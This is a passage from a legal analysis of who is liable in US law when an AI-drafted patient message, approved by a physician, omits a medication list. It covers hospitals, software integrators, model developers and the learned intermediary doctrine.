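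The boards' newer work is mostly about AI that acts with less supervision. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, especially for tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. The workgroup will also consider tools embedded in health systems' workflows, which would include AI drafts. Sherman (2026), a Federation lawyer giving personal views in the talk *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, says the workgroup's report is due in April 2027. A review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards found that 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023, and Sherman says most boards are still at the stage of awareness. Sherman also says that whoever signs a drafted note bears the exposure for it.

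### When the institution pays for the physician's mistake

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work, so the hospital in the warfarin case owes the patient damages if the physician is its employee and was negligent. *Advancing Medical Regulation*, an article in the Federation's journal, reports that 74% of American physicians are now employees.

A hospital may also be liable for a physician who is an independent contractor. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the patient would have to show that the hospital presented the physician as acting on its behalf and that the patient reasonably relied on this. A reply sent through a portal that carries the hospital's name would help the patient show both.

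Both routes depend on the physician's negligence. If the jury finds that the physician took reasonable care, the hospital is not vicariously liable either, and the patient must show that the hospital itself did something wrong.

### The institution's own negligence

American courts have held for decades that a hospital owes patients duties of its own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a student lost a leg after treatment for a fracture, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital. The court allowed the jury to consider the hospital's bylaws, state regulations and accreditation standards as evidence of what the hospital should have done. Lawyers could make similar use of newer guidance on AI. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI released a document on responsible use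 (Moundas, Palte and Uluocha, 2025, *New Health AI Guidance Features A Provider-Centric Approach*).

The hospital's first duty concerns its choice of tool. Hospitals must take reasonable care to check physicians' competence before admitting them to the staff, and a patient might argue that they should check a drafting tool the same way, though courts may find the analogy strained. A closer precedent is *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), which concerned defective jaw implants. New Mexico's Court of Appeals refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a product that the treating physician had selected, but left open whether the hospital had been negligent in failing to investigate the implants. The judges worried that such a duty might be expensive and merely duplicate the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That worry is weaker for a drafting tool that the FDA has never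 reviewed. A hospital-wide tool is also the hospital's choice rather than the physician's.

The hospital's most important duty in the warfarin case may be configuring the tool. If the hospital decided to withhold medication lists from "general" messages, a jury could ask whether a reasonable hospital would have done so without at least warning its physicians. Saving money or protecting privacy may be a legitimate reason for the limit, but neither explains the lack of a warning. If the integrator set the limit and the hospital could not change it, the hospital might still be negligent for failing to test the tool with a few questions about common drugs.

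Training is relatively cheap to provide and easy to document, so hospitals will cite it. It is only a partial answer, since even a 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. Showing staff a video is useful, but a hospital cannot reasonably assume that they will then catch the errors.

Monitoring means looking at how people use the tool after it goes live. Courts have been reluctant to require hospitals to supervise each treatment decision as a physician makes it, unless the departure from good practice was so blatant that administrators should have known. Searching a month of logs for drug advice that physicians approved within five seconds is much less work. The patient would argue that a reasonable hospital does at least that much, particularly if it already collects the logs.

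### An update that never happened

The Georgia Court of Appeals decided a closely related case about the duty to keep software up to date, *Henley J. Ambrose v. Saint Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, Inc* (2014). Ambrose had spinal surgery in November 2010. The surgeon used the hospital's microscope, whose software controlled powerful xenon lamps. According to the complaint, the light was too intense and burned Ambrose's back. Ambrose alleged that the hospital had provided unsafe equipment, failed to update the software and failed to warn the surgeon of the risk, but did not allege that the surgeon had been negligent.

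Georgia requires patients who sue for malpractice to file an expert's affidavit with the complaint. Ambrose filed none, so the trial court dismissed the case, but the appeals court reversed. It distinguished professional decisions, which require medical judgement, from administrative or routine acts. It could not say that failing to update a microscope necessarily involved medical judgement, so the claim could go ahead as ordinary negligence. The judges had to assume that the allegations were true and did not decide whether the hospital was at fault.

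Four years later, Georgia's Supreme Court applied the distinction with the opposite result, throwing out a $22 million verdict because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury on ordinary negligence. ECRI's *Ambulatory Surgery* (2018) describes the patient, who suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen during a procedure for back pain. The court held that a surgeon's failure to respond to a device's readings was a matter for malpractice law.

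In Georgia, the physician who approved the warfarin draft would face a malpractice claim, while a hospital that forgot to install a corrected version of the software might face an ordinary negligence claim. It is harder to classify a claim over which facts the hospital chose to send the model. Physicians and nurses at Emory helped write the instructions, and deciding whether a model needs a medication list takes some medical knowledge, even though the choice looks like a technical setting. The classification matters to the patient because in an ordinary negligence claim she doesn't need the affidavit and professional custom carries less weight.

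### If the hospital required the tool, set quotas or knew about unread drafts

A hospital might require its physicians to start from the AI draft. This would not excuse the physician in the warfarin case, who could still open the chart and rewrite the reply. Sarah Matt, a physician Shryock quotes, acknowledges that many clinicians had no say in adopting these tools but says they are still responsible for what they sign. The Federation argues partly from choice, reasoning that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding to it appropriately. That reasoning is weaker if an employer made the choice. The American Medical Association wants whoever mandates a tool to bear the liability if the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk. Under existing negligence law, a mandate mainly strengthens the case against the hospital, because the hospital can no longer describe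 the tool as an optional aid.

Message quotas could do more damage to the hospital's defence. In Groningen, clinicians who used the draft typically spent about two minutes on a reply. At that pace, 60 messages take about two hours, so if a hospital allows one hour, a jury could conclude that it planned for physicians to skip some of the checking. These figures would help the physician less. A jury may take limited resources into account, but the last patient of the day is also entitled to competent advice, and the physician could have left some messages for the morning.

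A hospital that knows its staff approve drafts unread is in an even worse position. Negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and in many states knowingly disregarding a serious danger can also lead to punitive damages. According to Shryock, roughly 70% of physicians at the University of California San Francisco use a scribe, and no technical mechanism confirms that they have read a note before signing it. Robert Wachter, who chairs the university's department of medicine, doubts that anyone is fully attentive to the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. Most hospitals could report the same problem, and once they recognise it, they would be expected to address it.

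Complaints from staff also put an institution on notice. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes reports by Kaiser Permanente clinicians in Oakland that their AI scribe often produces inaccurate notes. The reports do not establish how common the errors are, but a hospital that has received such reports would have trouble defending a decision not to investigate. Never checking for errors would also be risky, since a hospital can be liable for dangers it should have known about.

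### Fifty-one decisions about software injuries

Most of this reasoning comes from general negligence law, because courts have rarely dealt with AI in medicine. For *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), the Stanford researchers Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and closely studied 51 decisions, some outside medicine, about physical injuries from AI or other software. The medical cases fell into three groups.

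The first group involves defects in software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs said a confusing interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Mello and Guha put *Ambrose* in this group and say the claim could proceed as negligence because the software had an administrative function, but the court gave a different reason. The software controlled surgical lamps, and the question was whether the hospital's failure to maintain it involved professional judgement.

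In the second group, clinicians consulted software before deciding on care. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, for example, a screening program classified a young adult as normal weeks before the patient died. The third group concerns software inside medical devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a mistake in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine, and the defendants included physicians, a technician and the clinic.

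The warfarin case belongs mainly in the second group, because a physician relied on the software's output. The missing medication list also makes it somewhat similar to *Lowe*, where the screen misled physicians.

Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle if they can't identify a specific design defect. They must explain how and why the software made an error, not just show that it did. A claim against the approver avoids much of this difficulty. A patient doesn't need to know anything about the model to prove that her physician failed to check a medication list. This may be why Mello, in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), expects that tools with a person in the loop are more likely to create liability for hospitals and clinicians. Human review may protect patients, but it also gives them someone easier to sue than the software company, which typically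 limits its own liability by contract.

Fifty-one decisions are a small and uneven sample. Many malpractice claims settle without a published opinion, and some of these decisions concern simple programs. Mello and Guha also found that courts do not clearly distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about an infusion pump could influence a case about a language model even though the two fail in different ways.

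### No judgment yet on an AI draft

No court is known to have decided a malpractice case over an AI-drafted note or patient message. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reported in September that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer interviewed for the article, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Claims can settle privately, and patients may not know that AI drafted their notes. The Criterion AI's *AI Medical Scribe Litigation Playbook*, a blog post, mentions three new suits in California, Texas and Massachusetts, but this is uncorroborated.

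The known lawsuits over AI scribes concern consent to recording. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes a proposed class action from November 2025 by a patient who learned of the recording from the visit notes. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports a similar suit filed in April 2026. These plaintiffs do not need to show that a scribe made an error or that anyone was physically hurt, so the cases will probably reveal little about who pays for a bad draft.

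### Should the approver answer for what the software left out?

The best argument for holding the approver responsible is that only the approver knows the patient. A physician may remember that this patient takes warfarin, or that she plays down her symptoms. The physician also has the chart, the training to interpret it and the last chance to stop the message. If approval carried no responsibility, physicians could send dangerous advice and blame the software, and patients would have little reason to trust a message with a physician's name on it.

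Approvers often know less than this argument assumes. Someone covering a colleague's inbox may never have met the patient, and even her regular physician cannot tell from the draft which facts the software left out. If the screen had shown "medication list not included", the physician would have known to look. Without that notice, a confident answer about a drug suggests that the software accounted for her other drugs.

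The objection is a convincing reason to hold others responsible too, but it does not clear the physician in this case. She could have opened the chart and checked for an interaction with ibuprofen without knowing how the software worked. The hospital and the integrator knew, or could easily have found out, that the tool answered some drug questions without a medication list, and they could have warned every physician who used it. A court can find all of them negligent, because one party's carelessness does not automatically excuse another's.

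The physician would have a much better defence if the chart were wrong. Suppose that another hospital had started the patient on warfarin and she mentioned it to the physician's colleague at an earlier visit, but an AI scribe left it out of the note. The colleague signed the note, and nobody added warfarin to the medication list. The physician answering the patient's message opens the chart, finds no warfarin and approves the reply. The physician has made the check that a competent physician ordinarily would. The colleague, who heard the patient mention the drug, was the only approver in a position to notice the omission.

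## When a vendor or model developer is liable under US product law

The patient in the warfarin case could also sue the company whose software left out her medication list. Strict product liability appeals to plaintiffs because they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. She would have to show that the company supplied a product, that the product was defective when it left the company's control, and that the defect injured her. It matters little that the hospital bought the software. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), and the maker of a drafting tool can foresee the patient more easily than a tractor company can foresee a bystander.

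State law governs these claims, so the answers vary. Federal law may also block some of them if the tool is a medical device.

### Whether the software is a product

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Electricity and some other things can also qualify if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible property, but services cannot. A drafting tool has features of both a product and a service. Epic supplies much the same program to many hospitals, as a manufacturer would, but each hospital pays for continuing access and changes the settings.

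Courts have traditionally refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the ideas in the book. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated like the charts. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that a risk-scoring model that New Jersey judges consulted before releasing defendants was not a product, partly because guidance and recommendations are closer to ideas than to goods. Schindel (2023), in *LS&HC Horizons 2023*, concluded that most American decisions had likewise not treated computerised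 information as a product.

The best-known ruling on a language model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, killed himself. The company argued that the app was a service rather than a product. Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed only so far as they arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible.

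The ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before any court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

Under Conway's approach, the integrator in the warfarin case would argue that words hurt the patient, just as they hurt the mushroom pickers. The patient could reply that the software withheld her medication list from the model. This is a good answer because it concerns a choice about how the software works, and she could give it without criticising any sentence in the draft. Her case would be weaker if the model had received the list and still given bad advice, because that claim is harder to separate from the advice itself.

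Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes from the defence side, finds three approaches in recent decisions. Some judges ask whether each feature has a physical counterpart. The missing list might pass that test, because the omission resembles a fax machine dropping a page. Others ask whether the whole platform resembles a product that a company designs, mass-markets and profits from. Epic's tool would probably meet that test. Lanphear's example of this approach, from a case against the dating app Grindr, is a recommendation that the district judge had not adopted when the parties ended the case. A third group separates content from the medium, as Conway did.

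Later cases have not settled the matter. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, but the court would not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The California Superior Court's February order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinates suits against OpenAI, twelve by the National Law Review's count, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. All these cases involve consumers using an app directly. A judge who accepts that ChatGPT is a product might still treat a drafting tool as a service if a hospital has heavily customised it.

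### Whether leaving out the medication list is a defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. The usual example is a rare bottle with cracked glass. The missing medication list isn't a manufacturing defect, because the software did what its designers intended with a message it had classed as general. The patient would have a better argument if the software was supposed to send the list and a fault dropped it from her message alone. Even then, a court might call the fault a design defect if every copy of the program contained it.

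The patient would naturally claim a design defect. Under the Restatement, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts call this the risk-utility test because it weighs the danger against the cost and drawbacks of removing it. Courts in some states instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and courts in others use both tests.

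She could propose several alternative designs. The software could send the medication list with every message, as UW Health's prompts did. If the list was missing, it could produce no draft for drug questions, or show the physician a notice that the list was missing. Suppose the list adds 500 tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for, and the integrator pays $2 per million tokens. Sending the list with a million messages would cost $1,000, less than the hospital bill for one bleeding ulcer. The integrator could reply that more data means more exposure of private information, slower drafts and more irrelevant warnings. These are valid concerns, but they carry little weight against the notice, which needs no extra patient data.

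She must also prove that the alternative would have prevented her injury. Sending the list helps her case only if the model would have used it. An expert could test this by running the same message many times with the list included, if the same version of the model is still available.

The closest medical precedent is the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). A physician in Virginia used Cerner's health-record software to order continuous monitoring of a patient's blood oxygen. (Mello and Guha describe it as an order for medication.) Yeary (2020) explains that the options the physician selected made the software default to a later start time. The patient did not get the monitoring the physician intended and suffered brain damage. The hospital had configured the software and used it for six years. The trial judge ruled for Cerner, but the appeals court held that a jury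 could find two design defects in the software.

*Lowe* helps the patient because the case against the vendor continued even though the hospital had helped configure the software and the physician had placed the order. But the Fourth Circuit was divided, its opinion is not binding precedent, and the court sent the case back without finding Cerner liable. Lowe also had to sue in negligence, because Virginia does not recognise strict product liability. Schindel thought the judges would have reached the same result under strict liability, but could not tell whether the case was an outlier or the start of a shift.

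A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a risk that it knew or should have known about. In *Lowe*, a customer had reported in 2009 that a physician's order had defaulted to the following morning, though nobody had reported an injury. According to Boranian (2022), who also writes for defence lawyers, the trial judge thought the complaint too different to matter, but the appeals court held that it put Cerner on notice and created a duty to warn. If one hospital had told the integrator that its tool answered drug questions without a medication list, other hospitals' patients could use that report as evidence that the integrator was on notice.

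The integrator would probably point to a general instruction to review every draft before sending it. The physician would not learn from that instruction what is missing. It is also a poor substitute for a safer design. Under the Restatement, a maker that can reasonably remove a danger should do so rather than warn about it and leave much of the risk in place. The learned intermediary doctrine determines whether a warning to the physician is enough without one to the patient.

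The patient must then show that a better warning would have changed the outcome. Conway noted in *Garcia* that a warning claim fails if the plaintiff never read the label or already knew the danger. The integrator could argue that a physician who approves drafts in seconds would have ignored another notice. The line "medication list not included" beside the draft would be harder to ignore than a paragraph in a training manual. If the hospital had chosen to exclude the list, the integrator could also argue that its customer already knew of the omission. But the physician did not know, and the integrator controlled what appeared on her screen.

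### The model developer and the component-parts rule

So far the defect has been in the integrator's software. OpenAI, whose model wrote the draft, did not decide which facts the model received. The law has a rule for companies in this position, which supply components for other companies' products. A component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm. A company that sells sound bolts is therefore not liable merely because a car maker used too few of them.

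Judge Conway applied the rule to Google in *Garcia*. Character Technologies' founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if they had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and computing services without which it could not have existed. Conway let the claim proceed on these allegations. She contrasted them with a case in which a company had designed car seats with the car maker Saturn, and the court did not consider that a substantial part in the integration.

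Her reasoning on computing services is debatable. Almost every AI product needs a cloud provider, and renting out computers is very different from designing the software that runs on them. If providing computing services were enough for liability, Microsoft might also face a claim over the warfarin draft. The allegation that Google supplied the technology itself is a firmer basis.

For a general-purpose model, the rule usually protects the developer from liability for the integrator's choices. Selling Epic the same model it sells to everyone else would not make OpenAI a substantial participant in Epic's product. Answering a few technical questions probably would not either. The patient would need evidence of closer involvement, for instance that OpenAI's engineers had helped choose the data for each type of message, or had tuned a special version of the model for patient replies and tested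 it without medication lists.

She could still argue that the model itself was defective, because it answered a drug question without asking what else she took. The Dartmouth researchers' results give her some support, because training made their models ask about medication more often. But the models were small, and most of their drafts still did not include such a question. OpenAI could reply that a model that asks more questions would be more irritating in most other uses, and that integrators who want questions can request them in the prompt.

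A plaintiff would also struggle to identify which part of the model was badly designed. The National Law Review noted in May 2026 that no specific piece of programming accounts for a language model's output, which makes the usual argument about alternative designs harder to make. The integrator has no such excuse here, because its filter is ordinary software and an engineer could presumably find the rule that excluded the medications.

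The developer's position would be weaker if it advertised its model for clinical messages. It could hardly argue that drug questions were someone else's unexpected use of the model, and it would have more reason to test how the model behaves when a patient's record is incomplete. A model with a known tendency to guess in that situation may not be a sound component for a medical product.

### When a person's approval breaks the chain

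Both companies would argue that the physician caused the injury by sending the draft. A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Another person's negligence usually doesn't qualify if the earlier wrongdoer could have foreseen it. An injury can also have more than one legal cause, and the Fourth Circuit reversed the trial judge in *Lowe* partly because she had required the plaintiff to rule out other causes.

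Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a manufacturer may be liable for a dangerous product even if someone else had a duty to inspect it and would have found the danger by doing so. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), Ford had left the final inspection and adjustment of its cars to its dealers. California's Supreme Court held that Ford could not escape strict liability for a defect by blaming what a dealer had done or failed to do. Unlike a car dealer, a physician who approves an AI's draft does not sell the product and owes her own duty to the patient. But the AI vendor, like Ford, has relied on someone else to catch its mistakes later.

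The lapse in the warfarin case was easy to foresee. Most physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed the planted errors, and anyone selling a drafting tool today could know that. A vendor that advertises the time its tool saves would also find it awkward to tell a jury that it expected physicians to open the chart for every message. On these facts, the vendor should remain liable for a defective design even though the physician was also negligent. The jury could then divide the fault between them.

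The result would probably be different if the physician had opened the chart, seen the warfarin and sent the draft anyway because she thought a few tablets would do no harm. She would then have known what the software left out of the prompt, so the omission would no longer explain her decision. The vendor would have a similar defence if she had read a clear notice about the missing list and deliberately ignored it, though a jury might find it foreseeable that a tired physician would ignore one more notice.

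Extraordinary misuse can also break the chain of causation. Suppose a physician wrote a script that approved every draft overnight without displaying any of them. If the vendor's software required staff to open each draft, as the software in Groningen did, the vendor could argue that it had not foreseen this misuse and had tried to prevent it. It could not argue this if its software offered a button to approve 50 drafts at once.

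### What the court decided in *Sampson v. HeartWise*

The decision vendors are most likely to cite is the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, from May 2023. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the developer's success to a licence that left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence was important, but the court's reasoning was more complicated, and the developer did not win on everything.

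Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests under a programme licensed from HeartWise and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees typed them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report, which listed his heart ultrasound as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner at the clinic told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later of an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

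His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two physicians. She argued that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care because a mistake in its report could foreseeably injure a patient. The judges agreed that a material mistake could, but they used the licence to decide which mistakes were HeartWise's responsibility. The licence left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" and required HeartWise to provide the software, enter the measurements correctly and return the report. The court concluded that HeartWise could be responsible for wrong data entry or inaccurate protocols (the rules the software used to classify results), but that the doctors were responsible for interpretation, diagnosis and referral.

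Sampson alleged failures to interpret the tests, diagnose the disease and refer her husband to a cardiologist. She did not allege that HeartWise had entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols. On appeal she argued that the programme was badly designed, but she had not put that in her complaint, and neither of her experts had testified to it. Her cardiologist said that the programme suited people in their fifties and expressly blamed the clinic, not HeartWise, for using it on a man of 29.

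The judges added that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, but both sides had agreed that the statute did not apply to HeartWise. They therefore upheld the negligence ruling for HeartWise.

The court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise. HeartWise's advertising had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and Joshua Sampson's mother testified that the family had looked at its website before deciding to go to the clinic. The court held that a jury could find that Sampson had relied on the advertising. It did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. One justice dissented on this issue, noting that Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about the programme from his sister. The court also reinstated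 the negligence claims against the clinic and the physicians, which they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss.

*Sampson* therefore gives the integrator in the warfarin case only limited help. A licence that leaves medical decisions to clinicians would help against a complaint that the integrator failed to diagnose or advise the patient properly, but not much against a complaint about which facts the software sends to the model, because that choice resembles HeartWise's protocols. The integrator would be better protected if its contract let the hospital choose those facts and the hospital had done so. The patient's lawyer should name the missing medication list in the complaint and find an expert who will testify that leaving it out was bad design.

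### Negligence, false claims and the Pieces settlement

If a court decides that the drafting tool is a service, the patient can still sue the integrator that made it for negligence. She would have to prove that the integrator failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by never testing the tool with questions about common drugs. In *Garcia*, Conway found that the plaintiff had sufficiently alleged a duty because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. In practice, a negligence claim over design needs much the same evidence as a product claim, since both depend on what a sensible designer could have done instead.

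Misrepresentation is a less promising claim for this patient. Joshua Sampson had apparently seen HeartWise's advertising, but this patient has probably never heard of the company that made the drafting tool. Her hospital may have relied on the vendor's accuracy claims, which could give the hospital its own claim. The patient would have a better argument if the reply ended with a notice, like the one in the San Francisco study, that a named person had reviewed it. She could say she took the ibuprofen because she believed someone had checked the reply. If the vendor supplied that wording and the software added it before anyone reviewed the reply, she might also have a claim against the vendor.

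Public officials can act on false accuracy claims without waiting for an injury. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged, under the state's consumer protection law, that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years it must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products, and must either explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them or hire an independent auditor to check them.

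Fox and colleagues showed that an advertised error rate means little without knowing how it was measured, and the disclosure requirement addresses that problem. But a settlement with no admission and no payment does not establish that the figures were false, and it does nothing for a patient who was hurt. In a later case, it might serve mainly as evidence that vendors knew regulators were examining such claims.

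### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

Congress could settle whether AI is a product by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks bills, lists four grounds on which people could sue a developer under it: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. The European Union already classifies AI systems as products in its new product liability directive.

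According to the summary in PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would also make a company or institution that deploys an AI system, such as a hospital, liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would limit a developer's strict liability if a deployer had made a major unauthorised change. In the warfarin case, liability would depend largely on whether the hospital had used a setting that Epic offered or had altered the tool in a way that Epic had not allowed. Emory seems to have used a setting that Epic offered when it rewrote the prompts.

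The bill has not become law, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws in August. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee when it was introduced and gained two more cosponsors in March 2026. Lanphear considers it unlikely to pass. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers approve it first.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws that would directly shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended, Bettelheim reports. Such laws might not protect the physician in the warfarin case, because the vendor would argue that the intended use includes reading the draft and checking the chart.

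California has already passed a narrower law. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing as a defence that the AI did so autonomously. In the warfarin case, OpenAI, Epic, the hospital and the physician could not avoid liability by saying that the model had produced the answer on its own.

AB 316 still lets a defendant raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so Epic could still argue in California that the physician's approval was a superseding cause. The law will therefore probably make more difference to AI that acts without anyone's approval. When a person has approved a draft, the vendor can blame that person and has little reason to blame the AI.

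## The learned intermediary doctrine

The integrator in the warfarin case never warned the patient about its drafting tool, and under the learned intermediary doctrine it may not have needed to. The doctrine lets a maker of prescription drugs or medical devices meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. Courts developed it for products such as pills and implants, and it suits AI drafts less well because a physician who understands ibuprofen may still know very little about the software that wrote the answer.

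### Origin in a drug case

The name comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeals decision that lawyers usually date to 1966. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, an arthritis drug, daily for about four years and permanently lost part of her sight. The drug destroys cells in the retina in a small share of patients, and its manufacturer, Sterling, argued that it had no duty to warn of so rare a reaction. Courts had accepted that argument for over-the-counter goods, partly because shoppers seldom know in advance that they are allergic to an ingredient and so could not use the warning. The court replied that a prescription drug reaches the patient through a doctor, "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer", and that a doctor who knew of the side effect and its symptoms would have a good chance of preventing the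 injury.

Sterling therefore lost the case that gave the doctrine its name. It had listed the danger on Aralen's "product card" in 1960, and its sales representatives gave the new card to doctors, but the jury could find that doctors rarely consulted the cards and might not notice a change. Sterling wrote to all doctors only in January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. It also blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature, but the court held that the company was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done" if it had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn them.

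Later courts used the same reasoning to protect manufacturers that had warned doctors properly. The American Law Institute included the rule in its 1998 Restatement. Section 6(d) requires the manufacturer to give reasonable warnings to prescribers and to any other clinicians who can use them to reduce the risk of injury. The manufacturer must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that clinicians will be unable to reduce that risk.

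The learned intermediary doctrine assumes that the clinician understands the risk, knows the patient well enough to weigh it for her, and can pass the warning on. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), Justice Groban adds that a patient who received technical warnings directly from the manufacturer might refuse treatment she needs.

### Claims the doctrine does not block

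The doctrine concerns only the duty to warn. Even if the integrator had fully warned her physician, the patient in the warfarin case could still argue that the software was badly designed because it withheld her medication list. *AI in Radiology*, a review of doctors' responsibility for AI, therefore overstates the doctrine by describing it as preventing patients from suing device makers directly.

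The doctrine also does not protect a maker whose warning to the clinician was inadequate. Groban explains that the patient can then sue in negligence or strict liability, although the maker still had no duty to warn her directly. A maker need not warn physicians of remote risks or risks the medical community already knows.

The doctrine may not apply to drafting tools. It covers prescription drugs and many medical devices, but nobody prescribes a drafting tool, and the patient never uses it. The integrator could argue more simply that the physician is the user and that makers ordinarily warn users. A court would then have to decide whether the integrator could reasonably rely on physicians to protect their patients, which is close to the question the doctrine raises.

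### Vaccine clinics, advertising and West Virginia

Courts have made exceptions where the clinician plays little part. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the maker of a polio vaccine had to warn the public directly, because people received the vaccine at mass clinics where no doctor weighed the risk for each of them. The patient could compare those clinics to a physician approving dozens of replies in a few seconds each. The comparison is imperfect, since her physician owed her individual care and could have opened her chart. It would be stronger if the hospital had made approval a formality and the integrator knew it.

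New Jersey's Supreme Court added an exception for advertising. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implant, to women on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*, allegedly without mentioning side effects or the pain and scarring that removal could cause. In *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al*, Justice O'Hern (1999) wrote for a five-to-two majority that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can owe them a warning, as well as their physicians. If Wyeth had dealt only with physicians, it would have owed the women no separate warning. Courts presume that a company's warning was adequate if it complied with the FDA's rules, but the patient can rebut the presumption. This exception would seldom help a patient injured by an AI draft, because integrators sell to hospitals.

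West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole doctrine in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007). Nancy Gellner died on the third day after she began taking Propulsid, prescribed by her doctor, and the drug's manufacturer wanted to keep the jury from hearing that it should have warned her personally. Chief Justice Davis disputed the common claim that nearly every state had adopted the doctrine. A federal court in Texas had counted 48 states, but its count included rulings by lower courts and by federal judges predicting state law. Davis counted only statutes and decisions of the states' highest courts, and found 22.

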